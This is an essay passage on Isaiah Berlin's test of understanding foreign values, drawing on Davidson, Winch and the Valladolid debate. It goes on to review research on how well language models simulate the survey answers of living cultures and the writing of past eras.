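Berlin's answer to the objection is that people who are imaginative enough and "try hard enough" can always understand remote values, so an observer who fails out of ignorance or disgust has not tried hard enough. This protects foreign peoples from hasty verdicts, but it may also mean that no value can fail the test.

If one outsider comes to understand a value, that proves the value is human in Berlin's sense, but an outsider's failure never proves that it isn't, because the next one might try harder. The claim that those who try hard enough always understand is true by definition if "hard enough" only means "hard enough to succeed", and then we learn nothing about human beings from it.

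The Azande defended their oracle in a similar way. They consulted it by giving poison to a chicken and watching whether the bird died. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) reproduces a passage from *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic* about the oracle's errors. The Azande saw as clearly as Evans-Pritchard did that an error needed explaining, but they explained it by witchcraft, sorcery or a broken taboo, so the failure of one mystical notion confirmed another. Someone who blames every failure of understanding on a lack of effort protects Berlin's test in the same way.

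Unlike the Azande, Berlin's defenders could specify in advance how much effort is enough. They might require an observer who speaks the language, has lived with the people for ten years and has nothing to gain from misunderstanding them. The test could then fail, but any such standard is arbitrary. Vico needed more than twenty years to understand the first humans, and a scholar who stopped after ten would have reported that nobody could understand them.

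Some kinds of evidence can help distinguish a value that nobody has understood yet from one that nobody could understand. One is whether the inquiry is making progress. Arthur Evans dug up clay tablets in the script called Linear B in Crete in 1900, but nobody could read them until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952. Before then, scholars had good reason to think the tablets contained writing, because the signs recurred in patterns, and in the 1940s Alice Kober showed that some words changed their endings as inflected words do. An outsider who can predict which trees a people will spare and what will offend them is in something like Kober's position, having found a pattern without knowing what it means. There is more reason to suspect that a value cannot be understood if several observers with different backgrounds and opposite prejudices understand the rest of a people's life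 but all get stuck at the same place.

It also matters whether newcomers can learn the practice, since every society has to teach its values to its children. If a community has worshipped wood for three generations, then ordinary human children have grown up to care about wood, and Berlin asks only whether someone raised in those circumstances could. This is a strong reason to presume that the values of any lasting society lie within the human horizon. It isn't conclusive, because children can pick up a habit without seeing any point in it, as they do when they learn to touch wood for luck. But it suggests that a value beyond the horizon is more likely to belong to an isolated individual or an invented people than to a real society.

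### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that human beings must have a great deal in common to recognise one another as speakers. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he attacked the idea that different peoples or periods might have wholly different systems of concepts, so that what is real in one is not real in another. He treated having a system of concepts as having a language, and said that two languages share a system if people can translate one into the other. A wholly different system would then be a language we could not translate at all.

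Any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech, which seems to rule out an untranslatable language quickly. Davidson thought this conclusion was true but needed an argument. Someone who believes in an untranslatable language must say what makes it a language. One suggestion is that it organises the world or experience. But organising a closet means arranging the shirts and shoes in it, and we could see that a language was arranging things only if we could already pick out the same things. Another suggestion is that the language fits the evidence. According to Davidson, fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true, so the untranslatable language would be one whose sentences are largely true but which we can't translate. He replied that we don't understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translating it. "Snow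 is white" is true if snow is white, and we can say the same kind of thing about a foreign sentence only by putting it into our own words.

Davidson then asked how translation begins. Suppose an interpreter knows only which sentences the speakers accept as true. He can't work out what the sentences mean without knowing what the speakers believe, or vice versa. He can start only by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, by his own standards. Davidson called this charity, and said it was "not an option" but a condition of interpreting anyone. In his example, a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different position. If your friend has good eyes and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you and has made no mistake about the boat.

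If Davidson is right, Berlin's example is weaker than it seems. A traveller who hears that a people worship trees because they are wood should first suspect his translation of "worship", "wood" or "because". He had some reason to call what they do worship. Perhaps they lower their voices among the trees and punish anyone who cuts one down. In that case he already understands that they revere the trees, and he knows what reverence is. If they do nothing of the kind, he has no reason to call it worship, and he no longer has to explain why they would worship trees for being wood.

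Davidson's argument, however, is about beliefs. He relied on the attitude of accepting a sentence as true and said that a fuller theory would also cover wishes and intentions. Two peoples could agree about boats, snow and the properties of wood and still live for entirely different things. Davidson extended the argument to desires in his lecture "Expressing Evaluations" (1984). The extension is plausible, because we can hardly identify what someone is trying to do unless many of his wants make sense to us, such as wanting to eat or to get out of the rain. But it shows only that people must share many values. Berlin's worshippers presumably ate and sheltered like everyone else, and Davidson's argument does not guarantee that anyone could ever see the point of their worship.

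Davidson also did not conclude that all human beings share one system of concepts, because he thought that if we can't make sense of saying that systems differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same either. Berlin needs a common human nature that limits human ends, and Davidson does not supply one.

### Winch on birth, death and sexual relations

Peter Winch, a British philosopher who drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, disagreed with Evans-Pritchard about the Azande in his 1964 essay "Understanding a Primitive Society" (Spanish version, *Para comprender a una sociedad primitiva*). He then replied in the same essay to criticisms by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. His problem, as *Synopsis of Winch* quotes it, was how to make "intelligible in our terms" institutions whose standards of rationality seem to conflict with our own.

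Winch and Evans-Pritchard agreed on a good deal, which Mounce (1973) illustrates with the example of rain in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, a reply to Winch's paper of the same title. Most people in modern societies have never investigated what makes it rain. They say that it has natural causes because that is how their society explains rainfall. Someone in another society gives another kind of explanation because he lives in that society, not because his brain is different. This supports Berlin, since it implies that an outsider who had grown up there would explain rain as his neighbours do.

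Evans-Pritchard and Winch disagreed over whether the Azande were mistaken. Evans-Pritchard thought the Azande reasoned well, but that their beliefs did not agree with reality because there are no witches. Winch objected that this treats Zande magic as a failed science. The Azande hoed and weeded their fields as any farmer would, and also performed rites for the crops. Winch compared the rites to a Christian's prayer, which may include a request but also expresses acceptance that the believer does not control the outcome. The rites might be a way of coming to terms with crops sometimes failing however well people work.

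Some of what Evans-Pritchard reported supports Winch. The Azande thought witchcraft was a substance in the body that sons inherit from fathers and daughters from mothers. It seems to follow that if one man was a witch, all his male kin were witches too. The Azande saw the force of this but did not accept the conclusion, and they went on asking only whether a particular person was harming them at a particular time. Winch thought that a European who pressed them to resolve the contradiction was the one who had misunderstood, because he treated as a theory something they used for handling misfortunes. This is a good defence of the Azande against the charge of stupidity, but it doesn't show that witches exist, and a man accused of murder by witchcraft might reasonably care whether they did.

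Winch then asked where an outsider should look for the point of a foreign practice. He answered that the idea of a human life involves birth, death and sexual relations, which he called limiting notions. Animals are born, mate and die, but human beings also have a conception of their lives, and these three notions shape that conception. The institutions that express them differ enormously between societies, but Winch held that the notions must have a central place in every society's institutions. He ended the essay by quoting Vico on the religion, marriages and burials of all nations.

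This explains why some of Berlin's trees were easy to understand. If people worship a tree as a symbol of fertility, an outsider can connect their worship with birth, which concerns him too. The Greeks and the Callatiae also had more in common than they realised. Both thought they owed their dead fathers something and were horrified at the idea of withholding it.

However, Winch shows only that all societies face the same questions, which they may still answer in opposite ways. A Roman father could order his household to abandon a newborn child, while other peoples have thought that nothing could be worse. Both regard a birth as something that people must respond to, but this doesn't give them a value in common. Some human ends also have little to do with birth, death or sex. Outsiders may struggle to understand someone who devotes his life to chess or pure mathematics, and learning how his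 society buries its dead won't help them much. Winch's claim that the three notions must be central everywhere also needs more support than Vico's list, since Vico had dismissed the reports that contradicted it.

Winch's limiting notions and Davidson's principle of charity together make it very unlikely that a whole people could be beyond understanding. An outsider will always find some beliefs he shares with them and some events that matter to both. But this common ground may not be enough for him to understand every value they hold.

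### Who may say that someone is not human

Berlin wrote that the wood-worshippers are not human "for me". He told Parekh in 1982 that values whose point he could not see even after accepting their holders' premises would be "genuinely outside my ken". Both phrases describe what Berlin himself could understand, and other people may understand what he could not. The human horizon is supposed to be the same for everyone, so he needs a reason to conclude that what he cannot understand lies outside it, and he gives none in these passages.

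Berlin himself had doubts about the word "human". Parekh had attributed to him the view that a being without certain basic capacities, such as telling fact from fiction, is "simply not human". Berlin replied that if he had said this, he had possibly gone too far. He was willing to call such a person mad, or to say that he had diminished responsibility, but he asked "how mad to cease to be human?" and whether the answer should be legal, moral or medical. He still thought that at some point he would be forced to say that someone was not human. But a person who has lost his reason can still be frightened or comforted, and his family usually has no doubt that he is human.

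Berlin also moves too quickly from judging a value to judging the people who hold it. If nobody can see the point of worshipping wood, at most the worship lies outside the human horizon. The worshippers also feed their children and answer a stranger's questions, and Davidson's argument implies that the stranger could not have understood their answers without understanding much else about them. Calling them not human because of one baffling practice ignores most of the evidence about them.

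In 1550 and 1551, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda and Bartolomé de las Casas argued at Valladolid over whether Spain could justly make war on the peoples of the Americas in order to convert them. Sepúlveda, a scholar of Aristotle who had never crossed the Atlantic, had described these peoples as little men with hardly a trace of humanity, and he cited human sacrifice as a reason for conquering them. Las Casas, a friar and bishop who had spent decades in the Americas, also thought human sacrifice a terrible error. But he argued that people who honour a god naturally want to give him the most precious thing they have, and that nothing is more precious than a human life. Sepúlveda used his failure to understand the sacrifices as an argument for war. Las Casas had his own motive, which was to stop the wars, but his explanation did not depend on his good intentions, and anyone could compare it with what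 the worshippers themselves said.

A Spaniard who felt only horror at human sacrifice could still have learned from Las Casas that there was something in it to understand. Davidson considers a similar chain of translation, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He answers that we would have to ask how we knew the Saturnian was translating, and might begin to doubt our translation of Saturnian. This problem is serious in the Saturnian case but less serious for Las Casas, who spoke his readers' language and shared their faith.

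When such witnesses disagree, we have no neutral judge to appeal to. Hertzberg writes in *Giving Hostages to Irrationality?* that Winch denied philosophy could judge the sense of words or the rationality of actions. Criteria of thought and action vary between cultures and practices, and they take their final shape when individuals apply them in particular cases. If so, Berlin's test always depends on a particular person's judgement, and it matters who that person is and what he wants. That is a reason to ask an observer like Sepúlveda how he knows, though not a reason to give up judging.

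### Why a failure proves less than a success

An outsider who comes to understand a value shows that it lies within the human horizon. Failing to understand it doesn't prove that it lies outside, though failure after years of trying is stronger evidence. Las Casas and Sepúlveda disagreed about the same religious practice. If Las Casas understood it, then what the worshippers sought in it lies within the human horizon, and Sepúlveda's failure to understand it is no evidence against this.

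People can also wrongly believe they have understood another way of life, as Herder did with Ossian. Davidson's charity adds a risk, because an interpreter who assumes that strangers are mostly right by his own standards may see them as too much like himself. But other people can check a claim to have understood, by asking the living or finding new evidence about the dead, whereas checking the claim that no outsider will ever understand would mean waiting for every outsider who might still try.

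So the test can show that a value is human but can hardly ever show that one isn't. This weakens Berlin's position less than one might expect, because his answer to the relativists depends on cases where people do understand ends that are not their own. He can still believe that human ends are limited in number, but he can't prove it by claiming that a particular people's values lie beyond the limit.

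## How accurately do language models reproduce the values of living cultures?

Researchers can check how well a language model represents a living culture by comparing its answers with what people in that culture tell interviewers. Many use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries standard questions since 1981. Interviewers ask how important religion, family and work are in a person's life, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, and whether divorce or abortion can be justified. A researcher tells a model to answer the same questions as a person from Kenya or Germany, usually several hundred times for each country, and compares the model's answers with the survey responses.

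A simulation can get each country roughly right and still get the differences between countries wrong. Simulated Kenyans and Germans can be more alike than real ones, or less alike, which makes them caricatures. Both errors matter for Berlin's test, because an outsider misses the foreign value if they see no difference and may mistake a stereotype for it if they see too much.

### Measuring the differences between countries

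Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured both errors with six questions from the survey, about respect for authority, happiness, trust in other people, abortion, signing petitions and national pride. They covered Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, each with between 1,003 and 2,596 respondents. They also gave a 50-item personality test to simulated people from three of these countries. The study used four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B and 27B, and Meta's Llama 2 13B. These have between 4 and 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

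The researchers built personas in three ways. The simplest prompt told the model only that it was an average human being born and living in a given country. The second method assigned a person from a one-line description to the country and expanded the description into a short profile. The third filled in a template with education, job, income, religion, politics, core values, hobbies and other attributes drawn from a fixed list. Each method produced 300 simulated people per country for each model.

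Chae and colleagues then calculated how far apart the countries were. For each question they averaged the countries' answers, counting every country equally, and measured how far each country lay from this average. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It takes the entropy of the two distributions mixed half and half (entropy is a measure of how spread out the answers are) and subtracts the average of their separate entropies:

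D(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − ½[H(p) + H(r)], where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Averaging it over all countries and questions gives one number for the real answers and another for the simulated ones. Dividing the simulated average by the real one gives the share of the real divergence that the simulation preserves. A share below 100 per cent means flattening, and a share above it means caricature.

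Suppose 70 per cent of people in country A and 30 per cent in country B answer yes to a question. The table shows how several simulations would score. Its middle column gives the usual error measure, the divergence between each country's simulated and real answers.

| Simulated yes in A and B | Error against the real answers | Share of the real divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 100% |
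| 55% and 45% | 0.017 | 6% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.030 | 0% |
| 90% and 50% | 0.039 | 127% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.047 | 484% |
| 30% and 70% | 0.119 | 100% |

The real gap is 40 points. Answers of 55 and 45 per cent give a gap of 10 points, a quarter of the real one, but only about a sixteenth of the divergence, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. The percentages therefore make the errors look larger than they are. For example, a share of 484 per cent comes from a gap only about twice as wide as the real one.

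The table also shows that a simulation can score better on ordinary accuracy even though it erases the difference between countries. The simulation that gives both countries 50 per cent has a smaller error than the one that gives them 90 and 50 per cent, which preserves the 40-point gap but overstates both figures.

In the last row, the simulation swaps the two countries' answers and still scores a perfect 100 per cent. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot detect this and recommend also checking the order of the countries. The ordinary error does reveal the swap, so a researcher needs both figures.

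### Naming a country and describing a person

When the prompt named only the country, the simulated answers showed 184 to 501 per cent of the real divergence, depending on the model and questionnaire. Detailed personas produced 14 to 59 per cent. On the values survey alone, the ranges were 184 to 461 per cent and 14 to 28 per cent. If the gaps stretched or shrank evenly, these figures mean that the country prompt made differences in values about 1.4 to 2.1 times their real size, and the detailed personas reduced them to between a third and a little over half. Short profiles produced 44 to 99 per cent of the real divergence.

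The detailed personas reduced the differences between countries most with every model and on both questionnaires, but they usually scored best on ordinary accuracy. Their answers diverged least from the real ones in six of the eight combinations of model and questionnaire. With the larger Qwen model on the values survey, for example, their error was 0.085, against 0.247 for the country prompt, but they kept only 27 per cent of the differences between countries. A researcher who chose a method by its accuracy would usually have chosen the one that made the countries most alike.

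The models' errors were also large compared with the differences they were supposed to reproduce. Chae and colleagues replaced every country's real answers to the values survey with the six-country average, which erases all the differences between countries. The resulting error was only 9 per cent of the simulations' typical error. Gemma with the short profiles kept 99 per cent of the divergence but still had the third-largest error of the twelve combinations on the values survey.

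The country prompt probably exaggerates the differences because it asks for an average person each of the 300 times. If nearly all the simulated Kenyans choose 2 on the ten-point abortion scale and nearly all the simulated Germans choose 8, their answers hardly overlap, whereas real Kenyans and Germans disagree among themselves and their answers overlap a good deal. With the larger Qwen model, the simulated Kenyans diverged from the six-country average more than six times as much as real Kenyans do.

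The detailed personas are more obviously flawed, because their attributes came from the same list for every country. A simulated Kenyan was as likely as a simulated German to have a given religion or set of core values. Chae and colleagues concede that this design may explain part of the flattening. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens when someone describes foreigners without learning about them than of what the models know.

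Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, also gave models little more than a place of origin, but found that some flattened the differences between cultures. He used a 36-item questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty, authority and purity to compare models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with people from 19 cultural contexts. People's answers varied most between cultures on authority, loyalty and purity, where Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied much less. Mistral 7B's answers differed reliably between cultures on only two of the 36 items, while a Qwen model of the same size gave reliably different answers on 34. The same Qwen model also came closer to the human answers than a Qwen model ten times its size.

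The two findings are compatible because Münker compared average answers, while Chae and colleagues compared whole distributions. If every simulated person in one country answers 4 and every simulated person in another answers 5, the averages are only one point apart, perhaps closer than the real averages, but the distributions do not overlap. "Caricature", as Chae and colleagues use the term, can therefore mean that a model has made people within each country too similar or that it has exaggerated the differences between countries.

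### Losing the variety within a country

People within a country disagree about values, and a model that misses this disagreement misrepresents them even if its average is right. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured how much of this disagreement models reproduce. She described real respondents from twelve countries in about sixty words each, covering age, sex, religion, trust in others, and whether their outlook was traditional or secular. Models then predicted how each person had answered six questions. She tested eleven existing models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five versions that she trained further on survey answers.

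For each country and question, she divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones. Only the base version of Llama 3.1 70B exceeded 1, with a ratio of 1.22. It had learned to continue text but had not gone through post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. After the first stage of post-training, a model built on it had a ratio of 0.59, and its accuracy had risen by less than one percentage point. Later stages did not restore the lost variety.

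The loss was greater for the seven non-Western countries than for the five Western ones. In the base model, the ratio was about the same for both groups. After the first stage of post-training, it was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others.

Training a model on the survey itself improved its accuracy but reduced the variety further. Ziaei's most accurate model predicted 57.9 per cent of answers exactly, but its ratio was 0.50 overall, 0.87 for Great Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria. Always giving the most common answer to each question, whatever the persona, would have been right 52.6 per cent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o.

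Some loss of variety is unavoidable, because a sixty-word persona does not determine how a person will answer, and a model that always gives the most likely answer will vary less than people do. Ziaei estimates that even a perfect guesser who knew only the personas would have a ratio of about 0.31 on average. Her most accurate model's ratio was well above this for the Western countries but below it for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so for those three it missed differences between people that it could have predicted from the personas. Making the model choose its answers more randomly hardly helped.

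Most of Ziaei's figures concern disagreement within countries, but on one question two models' answers also showed no differences between countries. Respondents rated how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Her most accurate model and GPT-4o both answered 1 for all 1,544 people in eleven countries. Most real people did choose 1, but the average was 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. Ziaei thinks the models have learned the socially desirable answer and apply it to everyone.

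If she is right, post-training works against Berlin's requirement that an outsider understand people whose views he condemns before he judges them. An outsider cannot do this if he assumes that every Kenyan already shares his own view of wife-beating. GPT-4o could still represent the disagreement, however. The variety on this question disappeared when the model answered as one person at a time. It returned when Ziaei asked the model to state how the answers would be distributed and then drew answers from that distribution, although accuracy fell by 12 percentage points.

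### Building personas from people's own answers

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tried to correct both models' average survey answers and the lack of variety in them. They used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places countries along two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. When they asked Gemma 4 31B to answer as a typical human being, its answers fell in the map's Catholic European zone. Naming a country moved the answers only part of the way towards that country's position.

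They then took real respondents from ten countries, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan, Moldova and Sweden, and turned each person's answers to the questions behind the map into short descriptions of their values. They asked twelve models, including three sizes of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, to answer other survey questions as that person would. In most combinations of model and country, the models predicted the average answers better from these descriptions than from the country's name or from facts such as age and education. The gains were largest for countries that the models otherwise simulated badly, such as Ghana. Adding a person's nationality to the description of their values made little difference.

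The simulated people still disagreed too little, so Abels and colleagues corrected the answers afterwards. For each question the model assigns a probability pₖ to each possible answer rₖ. Spreading these probabilities out adds variety but also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. They therefore combined the spreading with a tilt that restores the original average:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(βrₖ)

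T sets how much to spread the probabilities, and β is the value that keeps the average unchanged. They chose T using the other questions, so the correction did not depend on the answers it was meant to predict. The corrected distributions came much closer to the real ones.

This is the most encouraging result of the group, but much of the improvement came from asking people what they thought, as it did for the couples in the experiment by Eyal and colleagues. The models contributed by inferring from some of a person's values what he would think about other matters. A person who believes strongly in God will probably call religion important, but the connection between religion and confidence in the police is less obvious. The method can't work for a people nobody has surveyed, and the final correction changes only the numbers the model has already produced.

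Giving a model more facts about a person doesn't always improve its predictions of their survey answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B, up to eight facts about real American respondents, such as their income, religion and occupation. The facts produced no clear overall improvement and often made the predictions worse. Larger models might have used the facts better, since both kinds of persona tested by Abels and colleagues tended to work better with larger models.

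### Whose picture of the group?

A simulation of a group may be wrong because it reproduces what outsiders think of the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in "Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups" (2025) that most online text does not identify its author, so a model has little means of separating what members of a group write about themselves from what others write about them. They compared models' answers with those of members and of outsiders pretending to be members, and for some groups the models' answers were closer to the outsiders'. According to Ziaei's summary, they also found that models prompted with an identity reduce the diversity within the group to stereotypes. Their "flattening" is therefore a loss of variety within a group, whereas Chae and colleagues measured a loss of differences between groups.

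They studied demographic groups, such as people of one gender or race, so the result may not carry over to whole cultures. But the idea fits the exaggerated differences that Chae and colleagues found when they named only the country. A Kenyan rating his own happiness probably thinks about his health, work and children, while a German answering as a Kenyan thinks about how Kenya differs from Germany. Chae and colleagues did not collect outsiders' guesses, so we can't tell from their figures whether the models reproduced Kenyans' picture of Kenya or outsiders'. Researchers could test this directly by asking Germans to predict how Kenyans answer, then checking whether the simulated Kenyans' answers are closer to the real ones or to the Germans' predictions. If the model made the same mistakes as the Germans, it would have learned about Kenya mainly from people like them.

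This matters more for Berlin's test than the size of the errors, because a model that repeated other outsiders' impressions would present a reader with his own society's prejudices, written in the first person under a Kenyan name.

### Reasoning about another culture's concepts

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, designed a test called SAGE that requires a model to work out what a value means in a particular situation. Survey questions only record which values people hold. Scholars of several cultures helped to choose 210 concepts, and the researchers wrote 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish that place them in scenes such as a food festival or an art exhibition. The questions don't name the concept, so a model has to recognise it from the scene. Some concepts have no equivalent in the other language. For example,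 Guo and colleagues think the Chinese *yuan*, a kind of fated affinity between people, should not simply be translated as the Spanish *destino*.

The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.41 out of 1 in Chinese and 0.40 in Spanish. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.40 and 0.25. Scores generally rose when the researchers added a one-sentence definition of the concept, and rose further when they added a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it unprompted.

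A simpler explanation is that a detailed account of the cultural difference gives away part of the answer. The low scores should also be treated with caution. A fifth of the questions were true or false, so guessing on those alone should earn about 0.10, but a small Llama model scored only 0.04 in Chinese. Guo and colleagues counted missing answers as wrong, so that score probably reflects some answers that were missing or in the wrong form. They also write that models did better in Chinese than in Spanish, although their figures show the opposite for four of the seven models. Newer models may do considerably better.

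SAGE is still closer than a survey to the activity Berlin described, because it tests whether a model has learned a people's concepts well enough to recognise them in use, which Geertz thought was most of what an anthropologist does.

### What a match with a survey can show

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models, including some stronger than GPT-4o, with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work and their attitudes to change. The list of models closed in mid-June 2026 and included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received the profiles of 100 employees, with details such as age, education and position, and filled in the questionnaire for them in Lithuanian. The study covers one country and workplace attitudes, so it can't show whether these models flatten differences between cultures,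 but it shows how well recent models can reproduce the answers of a real group whose language has fewer than three million native speakers.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored each set of answers from 0 to 1 on features such as how often people chose each answer and how answers to different questions were related. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.886 against the whole sample. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.814, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.789. GPT-5.5 scored 0.609, near the bottom, so newer or better-known models did not reliably imitate people better. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning. When the researchers allowed six of them more, three improved and three got worse. The simulated employees also used a narrower range of the answer scale than the real ones, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

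For comparison, the researchers used a statistical method that involves no language model. It generated random answers with the same frequencies and correlations as the answers of the other 163 employees. It scored 0.824, slightly higher than the best of the 37 language models. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the method used other employees' answers to the same questions. But it shows that a method with no understanding of what work, loyalty or ambition mean to people can match a survey as well as the best language model. So a good match is not evidence that a model has grasped the values behind the answers.

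Surveys also leave out much of what an outsider needs to know. Of two people who say they are "very proud" of their nationality, one may be thinking of a war of independence and the other of a football team. Chae and colleagues note that translation and the way people tend to answer surveys also contribute to the measured differences between countries, so even the real figures don't reflect values alone. Berlin asked whether an outsider can see why anyone would hold a value, and counting the people who hold it doesn't answer that.

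A poor match is more informative, but the model may still know the people's values. The cause may be the persona, as it probably was with the list of attributes that ignored the country, or post-training, as it seems to be with GPT-4o's answers about wife-beating. Before concluding that a model knows nothing of a people's values, a researcher should ask for them in another way, such as by requesting the distribution of answers instead of one person's reply.

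A good match does show that a model has absorbed some of the connections between people's circumstances and their attitudes. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed a profile from an ordinary employee to a manager, the models' answers shifted in the same direction as the real difference between the groups and by about the same amount. Changing the gender hardly affected the answers, and the real employees showed no reliable gender difference either. A model without this knowledge would be a poor guide, because it would explain why people live for things they don't live for. But the knowledge helps at most with working out what people are aiming at, which is one step in understanding another way of life. A correct prediction that most people in a country call religion very important doesn't show that the model, or a reader who relies on it, has any idea what they find in religion.

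## Can a language model speak from within a past age?

Researchers can ask Kenyans to check a model's simulation of a Kenyan, but they cannot ask Victorians about a simulated Victorian, so a model's mistakes about the past are harder to catch. The past is also the case closest to the concerns of Vico and Herder, who both warned scholars against judging an earlier age by the assumptions of their own. The warning applies at least as well to a commercial language model, because most of its training text is recent.

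These assumptions can be hard to see. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to the question of what makes blood flow through the body. The answer in an 1888 medical textbook is that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". A present-day model's answer was that the heart's contraction and relaxation are the "primary driver". Every word of the second answer existed in 1888. But "real cause" implies only one cause, while "primary driver", a phrase rare before 1960, leaves room for others. A reader who took the second answer for a Victorian one would be misled about how Victorian doctors reasoned, even though the answer is right about the heart.

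### Prompting, fine-tuning and training from scratch

The cheapest way to get period writing is to prompt a modern model, for instance to continue a passage in the style of 1913. The model still contains what it learned about later events. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare it in *History LLMs* to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot help knowing about the Holocaust and the Second World War. Fine-tuning trains a modern model further on a few hundred or a few thousand period passages, which changes the model itself but doesn't erase what it learned before. Researchers can also train a new model from scratch on texts written before a cut-off date. Such a historical language model should contain no later ideas, but it costs more to make and has far less text to learn from.

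*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) compares all three methods on books published between 1905 and 1914. Each model continued passages from these books, and an automated judge estimated when the results were written. OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted with the date and one example, produced text that mostly looked like twenty-first-century writing. Its dates lay 0.310 from those of genuine passages on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure Chae and colleagues used, and giving it twenty examples made the result slightly worse (0.350). GPT-1914, a very small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. A smaller version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on about two thousand passages, scored 0.002.

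One passage, from 1913, introduced the use of "cold light" in photography. GPT-4o continued it by discussing wildlife and candid pictures of people. GPT-1914 continued it by discussing collodion paper and gelatine plates, which sounds much more like 1913, although its instructions on exposure and temperature make little sense.

The automated judge could only estimate dates, so the researchers also used human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One encyclopedia entry described Alsace as German territory, for example, and another explained beriberi as a fungal disease. A writer in 1913 described a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen a photograph of a world without an atmosphere. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned the small GPT-4o on the pairs, and tested it on questions they had held back.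 Three expert readers then judged whether answers were plausible for 1914. They accepted 48 per cent of the answers from the small GPT-4o, 64 per cent from the full-sized one and 80 per cent from the fine-tuned one. The readers found the task very difficult, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound, and their judgements agreed only moderately.

New readers then saw four answers to each question and had to pick the one genuine period text. They chose it 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, GPT-4o's 10 per cent and the small GPT-4o's 4 per cent. Had they guessed at random, they would have chosen each about 25 per cent of the time. So fine-tuning, which cost $29.50, produced answers that passed the automated judge but usually did not fool human readers. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation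 might require training on period text from the start.

Human readers are also poor judges of the past. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026, *TIMECAPSULE*) trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on texts from 1800 to 1875 and showed two literary scholars twenty paragraphs, half of them genuine. One scholar identified every machine-written paragraph, while the other took 40 per cent of them for human work, including one he described as "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian". Each mistook 40 to 50 per cent of the genuine paragraphs for machine text. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" dated from the 1990s. Two readers are too few to establish an error rate, but their mistakes show that experts, too, judge authenticity by their own picture of the period, which real Victorian writing doesn't always fit.

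### Talkie and Ranke-4B

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie in April 2026 and described it in *Introducing talkie* (2026). With 13 billion parameters, it was the largest historical language model they knew of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because works published by the end of 1930 are in the public domain in the United States.

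Keeping modern information out of the training data proved difficult. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts, so Talkie's makers used older software that garbles many words. Some documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have modern introductions. A filter caught much of this, but not all. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could describe Roosevelt's New Deal, and the released version can mention the United Nations and the division of Germany.

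Talkie's training for conversation exposed it to more modern influence. The makers began with question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Then they had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate how well Talkie's answers followed instructions, and trained Talkie to favour the higher-rated ones. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between Talkie and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues admit that this shapes Talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and report that the smaller version answered in the style of internet lists after the process. Talkie's opinions may therefore come from old books, but it learned how to answer partly from models of 2026.

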